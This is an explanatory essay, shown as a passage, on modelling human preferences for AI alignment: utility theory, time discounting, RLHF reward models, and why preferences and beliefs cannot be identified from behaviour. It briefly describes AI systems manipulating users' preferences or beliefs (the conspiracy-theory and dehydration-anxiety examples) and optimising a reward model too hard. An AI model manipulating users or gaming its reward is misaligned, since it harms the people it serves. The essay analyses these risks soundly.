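# Estimating and Aggregating Human Preferences over Time and under Uncertain Beliefs for AI Alignment

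## Preferences, beliefs and how AI systems learn from them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In many of its methods, developers collect evidence of people's preferences, fit a numerical score to that evidence, and train a system to behave in ways that score highly. This is difficult because people's preferences change over time and often depend on beliefs that may be uncertain or false.

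The methods use ideas from decision theory, which studies how a person's choices fit with their beliefs and values, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

### Preference and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person acts on it. Some economists instead equate preference with choice, an approach they call revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, a smoker who would rather quit but lights a cigarette anyway has acted against a preference.

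Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, meaning that a person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend, because some people may be unable to rank a career against a friendship.

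If a person's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

Ordinal utility is not enough for choices that involve risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She most prefers to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, and least prefers to be wet. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

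| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. Suppose the utilities are instead 8 for dry and unencumbered, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 2 for wet. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The advice changes because staying dry with the umbrella was halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first scale, but is only a third of the way up on the second. A utility function is cardinal when the spacing between its values carries information like this.

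Lotteries can measure the spacing between ranked options. Suppose someone ranks Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from worst to best as holiday destinations, and can choose either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between the other two. If the person is indifferent when the gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

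In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this procedure is legitimate if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. The person can then be represented as maximising expected utility. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that the ranking of two lotteries does not depend on what they have in common. Many people violate independence in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and many of them see nothing irrational in doing so. The theory therefore describes consistent preferences better than it describes how people actually choose.

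### Belief and utility in one choice

In a lottery the probabilities come with the option. The walker has to supply her own, and the statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of 1954 around people in her position. It has three ingredients: states of the world, which the person does not control (rain or no rain); outcomes, which the person cares about (a wet stroll, a comfortable one); and acts, each of which pairs every state with an outcome. The expected utility of an act f is

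U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability that the person assigns to each state, and u is the utility of the outcome that f yields there. P stands for belief and u for what the person wants.

Suppose an observer sees the walker leave the house with her umbrella. With the utilities in the table, she takes it whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. If carrying it bothers her less, so that being dry with an umbrella is worth 8 instead of 5, she takes it whenever she puts the chance of rain above 20%. The observer therefore can't tell from this choice alone whether she firmly expects rain or is only slightly worried about it and hardly minds carrying the umbrella.

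Savage showed that a rich enough pattern of preferences reveals a person's beliefs separately from their desires. Suppose a person can bet on a coin landing heads or on it landing tails, and would win the same prize either way. Because the prizes are identical, a strict preference for the first bet can only mean that the person thinks heads is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

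However, this requires strong assumptions. The person must have preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leads to a wet walk even when it does not rain. Each outcome must also have the same value in every state, so "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Nobody observes choices over such a wide range of acts, and ordinary behaviour generally does not let us separate beliefs from utilities.

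### Decisions in sequence

Most of what an AI system does, and most of what people do, consists of many decisions in which one affects the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates its parts with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F:

- The state, s, is the current situation: here, the room temperature.
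- The action, a, is what the decision-maker does: heater on or heater off.
- The transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the next state will be s′ after action a in state s. For the thermostat they describe how fast the room warms and cools.
- The reward, r(s, a), is a number for each step: 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target, 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.
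- The policy, π(a | s), is the rule for acting, stated as the probability of each action in each state. One candidate is "on below 70°F, off otherwise".
- A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further reference to the past. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

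r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, three comfortable steps in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The reward function plays the same role as the walker's utility, except that the value is spread over time.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. A chess game is easy to score, but for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody can write the reward function down. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers a reward that could explain observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly the best way to pursue that reward. A system can then train on the inferred reward and act sensibly in situations that the demonstrations never covered. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement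 Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

People act on the transition probabilities they believe to be true. A driver who takes a slow road may like the view or may be wrong about the traffic. Economists often deal with this ambiguity by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It appeals to researchers because they can estimate the true probabilities from data and then treat the beliefs as known.

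### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a system's outputs, rather than demonstrations as in inverse reinforcement learning. OpenAI established the standard RLHF procedure for language models with InstructGPT in 2022, and used the same methods for ChatGPT. Lambert describes the procedure in three steps.

Developers begin with a language model that can only continue text. They train it further on about 10,000 questions paired with good answers, until it reliably answers a question instead of adding more questions.

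Next, the developers collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a human labeller marks which is better. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

In the last step, the language model answers another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising too hard against it produces high-scoring answers that people do not like.

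The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeller picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that the labeller chooses A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. During training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so surprising choices move the scores more.

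Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning commonly allow for human error with Boltzmann rationality, a close relative of this formula. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β · expected utility), where β = 0 means choosing at random and a very large β means almost always choosing the best option. With β = 1, the walker, whose options have expected utilities of 5 and 4, takes her umbrella 73% of the time. Expected utility depends on the person's beliefs, which a researcher could in principle model separately. A Bradley-Terry score doesn't separate beliefs from preferences, so if a labeller prefers an answer because they wrongly believe its facts are right, that mistake raises the answer's score.

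RLHF also simplifies the decision process. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and in the standard setup the episode ends after the answer, so there is no next state and no discounting. By 2026, RLHF had become one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It remains a main way for language models to learn people's preferences, as opposed to correct solutions.

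### Two simplifications and a hard case

Standard training therefore makes two simplifications by using one fixed reward function and no explicit model of what the person believes. The first simplification is nearly universal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (a variant of RLHF with no separate reward model) all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The paper also disputes that preferences are the right target at all.

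The simplifications do little harm for many purposes. Someone judging which of two summaries reads better can see everything relevant and will probably make the same choice next week. Lambert considers the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. The simplifications are more likely to cause problems when an assistant deals with the same person for months, or when the quality of an answer depends on facts the person cannot check.

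*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the first kind. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her some fast food.

Alice held both preferences, but at different times. The earlier one has a special claim because she foresaw the later request and asked for a refusal. Yet an assistant that denies an adult her dinner because of an old instruction is not obviously serving her. A reward function fitted to the earlier Alice favours refusing, and one fitted to the later Alice favours ordering. A designer could include Alice's state of mind in the state s, so that a single function covers both periods, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this does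 not settle the moral question of whose evaluation should govern tonight's order.

It is also unclear how anyone could know what Alice now wants, because the assistant would receive the same request for any of several reasons. She may care less about her health than she did. She may care just as much, but have had good news from a doctor or read something false about fast food. Or she may be tired and will regret the meal by morning.

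Millions of users may be in Alice's position. Some would want the assistant to hold them to their word and others would be furious if it did, so a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons has to choose a way to combine them. Measuring each person's utility carefully does not solve this, because a utility scale built from one person's preferences has no common unit with anyone else's. Two users could rank every option and every lottery identically, even though one finds a refusal unbearable and the other finds it a mild nuisance. Theorems also limit what any aggregation rule can achieve. Carroll and colleagues liken combining preferences across people to combining one person's preferences over time, where there is the further difficulty that what the assistant does now can change what the person wants later.

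## Preferences held at a time and given a belief

To describe Alice's case exactly, each of her preferences needs three labels: who holds it, when, and with what beliefs. For a person i, at date t, with beliefs b, the expected utility of an act f is

U(f | i, t, b) = Σ b(s) · u(f(s) | i, t).

This is Savage's formula with b in place of P and a u that can differ between people and between dates. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the same construction in machine learning, defining the reward of an action under a belief as the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the belief.

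The function u represents final preferences, meaning what the person wants for its own sake, while U also reflects instrumental preferences, which depend on what the person thinks an act will bring about. The walker takes her umbrella when she puts the chance of rain at 60%. If a forecast lowers that to 40%, leaving it at home is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it. Her preference about the umbrella reverses, but u stays the same. One can also combine a person's u with beliefs they do not hold to work out what they would prefer if they knew more.

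A person, date and belief don't always determine a single ranking, though the definition assumes they do. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate rather than the equivalent mortality rate. If people construct their preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, they may have no settled ranking until someone asks them for one.

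### The date of a preference and the date of its outcome

On Monday, Alice can have a preference about Friday's dinner. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, kept these two dates apart. If t is the date on which a person evaluates a plan, and k is the date of each outcome c in it, the value of the plan at t is

V(t) = Σ D(k − t) · u(c, k),

where the sum runs over the dates k. D is the discount function, which depends only on how far away the outcome is. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. He may value it because that is his birthday, in which case its weight stays the same as the day approaches. But if it counts for less now because it is months away, its weight will grow.

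Preferences about the order of events can also look like changes of mind. Someone who wants dessert after the main course will turn down cake at seven and ask for it at eight. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) distinguishes these preferences from both preference change and discounting. A reward function can represent a preference about order by scoring the whole sequence of events instead of each step.

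### Discounting and present bias

Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by the same factor δ, just as γ does in a Markov decision process. With δ = 0.8, 120 tomorrow is worth 96 today, so the person would rather have 100 today. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by 0.8³⁰, so the person still prefers the earlier 100. Strotz proved that, for preferences of the form above, exponential discounting is the only kind under which people who keep reconsidering their plans always stick to them.

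Present bias is an extra weight on whatever is immediate. The usual model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which outcomes now, one period away, two periods away and so on have the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

with β below 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Boltzmann rationality.) Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 to model how generations care about one another. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used it for conflicts within one person, such as someone who wants to start saving next year and then, when next year comes, wants to put it off again.

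Suppose that β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and that money is worth its face value on the day it arrives.

| Options, as seen today | Value of the sooner payment | Value of the later payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 today or 120 tomorrow | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 today |
| 100 in 30 days or 120 in 31 days | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 120 in 31 days |

Thirty days later the 100 is available immediately, and the person takes it instead of the 120. The same reversal happens for any β below 100/120, or about 0.83. The person's preference today for the 120 conflicts with their preference 30 days later for the 100, even though β and the value of money stay the same.

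Strotz thought that a person who foresees the conflict has two options. They can restrict their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can pick a plan they expect to follow. If Alice is present-biased, her instruction to refuse later requests is an attempt to restrict her future choices.

### Four explanations of a changed choice

Present bias is only one reason Alice might order fast food after asking for healthy meals. Each of the four explanations below changes a different part of the formulas.

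| What changed | How it could explain Alice's order | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs, b | She has read, wrongly, that fast food is safe for someone with her condition. | She goes back to healthy food when someone corrects the mistake. |
| Her final preferences, u | She now cares more about enjoying her meals and less about her health. | The new choice persists with the same beliefs, in the same circumstances and for meals at any distance in time. |
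| Her situation, s | She has eaten salad all week and wants something different. | When she gave the instruction, she would have said that she'd want a burger after a week of salad. |
| The time until the outcome, k − t | Dinner is now minutes away. | She still picks healthy food for next week, and she would have picked fast food for an immediate meal when she gave the instruction. |

Whether a change counts as a new situation or a new preference depends partly on how finely an observer describes the outcomes. Suppose Alice wants a burger only when she is hungry. If the outcome is "a burger when hungry", she has valued it all along. If it is just "a burger", her hunger looks like a temporary change in u. With fine enough descriptions, an observer could treat every change of preference as a change of situation. The dispute over whether passing states such as hunger count as changes of taste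 goes back to economics papers from the 1950s and 1970s, according to Carroll and colleagues.

Testing a person's preference can also change it. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

### What repeated choices can show

*Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, gives a typical argument for present bias. When thirsty people could have juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took it now, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by 20 minutes. Choices can also change because tastes vary. For example, a person who has just had a salad may want a burger today and a salad next week. *Time Preferences* argues that changes of this kind should go in random directions,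 while people's choices often shift in the same direction.

Comparing near and distant options is not enough to show that people abandon their plans. For that, researchers have to ask again later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, did this with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. From each student's choices he estimated three amounts:

- x₁: on the first day, the smallest payment in one week that the student would take instead of $100 now.
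- x₂: also on the first day, the smallest payment in five weeks that the student would take instead of $100 in four weeks.
- x₃: four weeks later, the smallest payment in one week that the student would take instead of $100 now.

A student is time consistent if x₂ = x₃, because the two questions concern the same payments on the same dates. The student's preferences are stationary if x₁ = x₂, so that only the gap between the payments matters. They are time invariant if x₁ = x₃, so that the student treats "now or next week" the same way in both sessions. Any two of these properties imply the third. A present-biased student with otherwise stable preferences might give amounts of 106, 102 and 106. If the amounts are 102, 102 and 106, something changed between the sessions.

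More than half of the students were time consistent. About half of the others had stationary preferences, so they showed no special impatience for immediate money on the first day. Present bias therefore does not explain why they chose differently later. Halevy suggests that some of them unexpectedly needed cash, which would be a change of situation. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) reports a field experiment and concludes that when people are short of cash, a failure of stationarity or of time consistency alone cannot identify hyperbolic discounting.

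About a quarter of the time-consistent students in Halevy's study did not have stationary preferences. Nothing is wrong with that combination. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who has a particular preference about wine on day 10 and agrees with their future self about it, but still violates stationarity.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, challenge the argument from random tastes. They discuss a 1998 experiment in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that people with no present bias could also switch from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day, which would make the healthy snack better by 5 units of utility, and an 80% chance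 of feeling normal, which would make the unhealthy one better by 1. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so the person picks it. On the day, the person will switch to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time.

Estimates of β are just as fragile. Strack and Taubinsky consider workers who plan to split a task equally between two days but on average do only 45% of it on the first. Their estimates of β from these figures range from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future. The result depends on the assumed cost of effort and on what the workers learned between planning and working.

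For a broad class of preferences, choices of this kind rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair of options, which rarely happens. The published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), shows that researchers can still identify time inconsistency when they can put a price on each option. For example, they could ask a person a week ahead, and again on the day, how much money in the distant future they would give up for a snack. This works if the person values that money the same on both dates. An assistant that has only a record of Alice's orders can't use this method, because the record doesn't show how much future money she would give up for each option.

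### A decision process in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to people whose evaluations change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, keeps the world states s and the AI system's actions a, and has three other parts:

- Θ is the set of cognitive states, θ, that the person could be in.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next world state and cognitive state will be s′ and θ′.
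- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step, with a separate reward function for each θ.

A person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which the AI's actions can change. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown them. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and assigns the same action a reward of 100.

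Each version of Bob also has views about what should happen to the other. The original Bob would not want to see the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The DR-MDP can express this because it can use the θ from one date to score a step on another. As with Alice, the model does not determine which Bob the system should serve. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists changing preferences among the open problems of RLHF.

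θ covers two of the three labels, the date and the belief, along with emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output for a person in state θ, and current methods do not separate these influences. For a weak chess player, such a method might output a reward function that favors losing. A person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another will seem to have a new reward function if the method has no record of meals.

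### Separating tastes from beliefs

Kanwal and Tran split the cognitive state into preferences, θ, and beliefs about the world, b. For example, suppose Alice gets 4 units of utility from a burger but loses 10 if it harms her health. If she puts the chance of harm at 60%, the burger is worth 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and she doesn't order it. If a misleading article lowers her estimate to 20%, its value rises to 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and she orders it. She would also order it if she still put the chance at 60% but came to care half as much about the harm, since 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.

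The original DR-MDP represents both changes as moves to a new θ. Once beliefs are separate, the model predicts that correcting the article would reverse only the change the article caused. Designers can also ensure that an assistant cannot score well by misleading Alice. For example, Carroll and colleagues suggest evaluating each step as she would if her beliefs were correct.

The drawback is that a researcher must now infer both a person's preferences and their beliefs, which are both hidden, from the same choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier attempts to do this, including a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang for inferring a person's reward function together with their beliefs about how the world responds to actions.

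Some changes are hard to classify as changes in either belief or preference. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can persuade him to aim for three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. Charlie then has a new belief about the danger, a new emotion and a new target. When he learns the truth, he may drop the target, or he may have come to want it regardless. Kanwal and Tran allow beliefs and preferences to affect each other, which is more realistic but makes it harder to predict what correcting a belief will do.

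The formula also treats beliefs only as probabilities. If worrying about her health makes Alice miserable, false reassurance does her some good, so her beliefs must also count as part of the outcome. Carroll and colleagues favour modelling beliefs separately, but they point out that this still requires moral choices, such as whether to judge an outcome by the person's actual beliefs or by correct ones.

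### Layers of preference

Kanwal and Tran also divide θ itself into four layers that a person has at the same time. In Alice's case they might be:

- Short-term wants: she craves a burger.
- Instrumental goals: she wants to eat well in order to recover.
- Identity: she wants to be someone who keeps her resolutions.
- Values: she cares about security and about the people who depend on her.

This allows another possible explanation of her order. All four layers may be unchanged since she gave the instruction, but tonight she is tired and gives in to the craving. The conflict was already there, and neither instruction expresses her whole preference.

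Kanwal and Tran propose to measure how much the layers conflict. If each layer on its own gives a probability to each action, one suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits when two layers give the same probabilities to 1 bit when no action is possible under both. Suppose Alice would order the burger 90% of the time if she followed only her craving, and 10% of the time if she followed only her values. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits, compared with only 0.03 bits if the probabilities are 60% and 40%. If researchers trust only the order in which each layer ranks the options, they can instead count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. Kanwal and Tran would add up the conflict over time and require an AI system to keep the total below a limit.

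The proposal is a theoretical sketch, and nobody has yet shown that the four layers can be recovered from data. The instrumental layer also overlaps with the belief state, because whether Alice wants to eat well in order to recover depends on whether she thinks it will help. More seriously, measured conflict falls just as much if Alice stops caring about her health as it does if she loses her craving. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including one that she should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it, but she might well endorse it if she no longer cared about her health.

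## Inferring preferences from behaviour when beliefs are unknown

Most of what an assistant knows about Alice comes from what she does. Her fast-food order could reflect either a false belief or a change in what she wants, and a longer record of orders may not help the assistant tell which. Behaviour alone does not identify what a person wants, meaning that no amount of behavioural data would single out one answer.

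### Nineteen unknowns and three observations

Take a Markov decision process with three states and two actions, and suppose an observer knows exactly how often a person chooses each action in each state. This amounts to three numbers, because the probability of one action in a state fixes the probability of the other. To explain them, the observer has to find:

- 6 rewards, one for each combination of state and action
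- 12 transition beliefs, because for each of the 6 combinations the person assigns probabilities to three possible next states, and any two of these fix the third
- 1 discount factor

Watching the person for longer makes the three numbers more precise, but it doesn't supply a fourth.

The choice probabilities do reveal differences in total value. Let Q(s, a) be the value to the person of taking action a in state s, including everything they expect to follow. If they choose with Boltzmann rationality and β = 1, then

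log[π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Under a logistic choice model, a driver who turns left at a junction 73% of the time, and right otherwise, values turning left 1 unit more than turning right. We can't tell from this figure how much of the difference comes from the road itself and how much from the place the driver expects to reach.

Rawat and Rust give a reward function that fits any behaviour, whatever the person believes and however patient they are. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, so that r(s, a) = log π(a | s). In this model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the actions. If every state has a value of zero, the future adds nothing, so Q(s, a) is just log π(a | s). The sum is then the sum of the choice probabilities, which is 1, and its logarithm is zero, which is consistent with the assumed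 values. The predicted choice probabilities therefore equal the observed ones. But the reward function doesn't explain the behaviour, since it gives an action a low reward only because the person rarely takes it.

This reward function belongs to a large family that all fit equally well. Let h assign any number to each state, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves behaviour the same. The person in effect receives h on entering each state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel, except for the payment on leaving the starting state, which no choice can affect. With three states, h has three free values. So even an observer who knows the person's beliefs and discount factor still has six rewards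 to find from three observations.

Equivalent rewards can make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the left road leads to a lake and the right road to a town. Ignoring discounting, here are two drivers who behave identically:

| | Driver who likes the lake | Driver who likes the left road |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the left road | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for taking the right road | 0 | 1 |
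| Reward for arriving at the lake | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for arriving in the town | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of turning left today | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of turning left if the roads swap destinations | 27% | 73% |

If roadworks reroute the left road to the town and the right road to the lake, and both drivers know this, only the driver who likes the lake changes direction. An assistant that had learned the wrong one of these reward functions would make no mistakes until the roadworks began.

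Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot failed in the same way. The robot had learned by imitation and could not move properly after the researchers disabled two of its legs. A second method, which learned the reward separately from a shaping term, let the robot develop a new crawling gait. That method's guarantee holds only if the outcome of each action is certain and rewards depend only on the state, so it would not cover someone who likes a particular road.

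Some predictions are reliable even though the data do not identify the reward. A toll of 2 units of utility on the left road lowers the total value of turning left from 2 to 0 for both drivers, so both now turn left 27% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general condition that the data identify a quantity if it has the same value under every reward function that fits the observed choices.

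### Beliefs and the value of money

The same difficulty arises in a single choice with no later steps. Suppose someone is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs 10,000 and pays out 100,000 after a loss. The insurance leaves them 90,000 better off if the loss happens and 10,000 worse off if it doesn't. Let q be their probability of a loss, and let k be the value of money to them after a loss, relative to its value otherwise. Being indifferent means that

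q · k · 90,000 = (1 − q) · 10,000, so q / (1 − q) = 1 / (9k).

The probability that explains the choice therefore depends on k:

| Value of money after a loss (k) | Implied probability of a loss | Would they buy if they learned that the probability was 7%? |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as otherwise | 18.2% | No |
| The same | 10% | No |
| Twice as much | 5.3% | Yes |

Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states. Money may matter more after a loss because there are bills to pay, but it can also matter less. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover. Extra money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together.

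Expected utility multiplies the utilities in each state by that state's weight, so doubling the weight and halving the utilities leaves the result unchanged. Even a complete list of a person's preferences over bets on an event would therefore fit any belief that gives the event a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Savage's proof avoids this by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. He conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious".

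An insurer that only wants to predict which policies people will buy can use any row of the table, but an adviser needs to know which row describes the person, because people in different rows react differently to the same news. If both learn that the probability is 7%, the person in the second row, who was overestimating the risk, should drop the insurance, while the person in the third row, who was underestimating it, should keep it.

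### When the person's errors are also unknown

So far we have assumed that the person acts sensibly given their beliefs, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a "planner", which includes false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. An observer who knows the person's entire policy π has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

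Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Alice's food orders are therefore compatible with each of these explanations:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to follow this policy.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
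- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Scientists normally dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here if an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Each explanation on the list is only a few lines of code longer. A sensible account of Alice's tastes and weaknesses contains more information than her policy does, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in that account gives another of almost the same length, in which she hates everything she seems to like.

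An AI system's regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The theorem is beyond dispute, but the argument about simplicity is less secure because it depends on the programming language. Some contrived languages can express the sensible account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude these by requiring a "reasonable" language, but nobody has managed to define that notion. The regret bound covers the worst case among all reward functions, including one on which Alice wants her assistant to poison her. A designer who thinks this very unlikely can expect much less regret on average, but the theorem implies that the designer could not have inferred that judgement from Alice's behaviour.

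The result also does not affect prediction, because all the explanations imply the same behaviour. It matters for a system meant to help Alice do better than she does on her own. Such a system has to assume which of her choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree on who is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions. Psychology can make an assumption more plausible, for instance by showing that people tend to underestimate inertia, but calling a throw a mistake still requires a view about what the thrower was aiming at.

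### What each assumption costs

Researchers have several ways to reduce the number of unknowns, and each can go wrong in its own way.

Assuming that people's beliefs are correct (rational expectations) removes 12 of the 19 unknowns, but people's mistakes then look like preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested this with simulated people who underestimated how often their actions would go astray. The more their choices differed from those of the well-informed person the method assumed, the larger the error in the inferred reward. This difference in choices predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, so a false belief that hardly affects behaviour may do little harm. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating transition probabilities, but according to Rawat and Rust, they still implicitly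 assume correct beliefs.

**A known anchor.** If the researcher also knows the discount factor and the reward for one action in every state, the three-state example has three unknown rewards and three observed probabilities, so there is exactly one solution. A 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction online used this approach. It assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, inferred what readers got from each chapter, and then simulated where the publisher should put paywalls. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, so the fit can't reveal the error. For example, an analyst who assumed that arriving at the lake and arriving in the town were both worth zero would conclude that every driver in the earlier table liked the left road.

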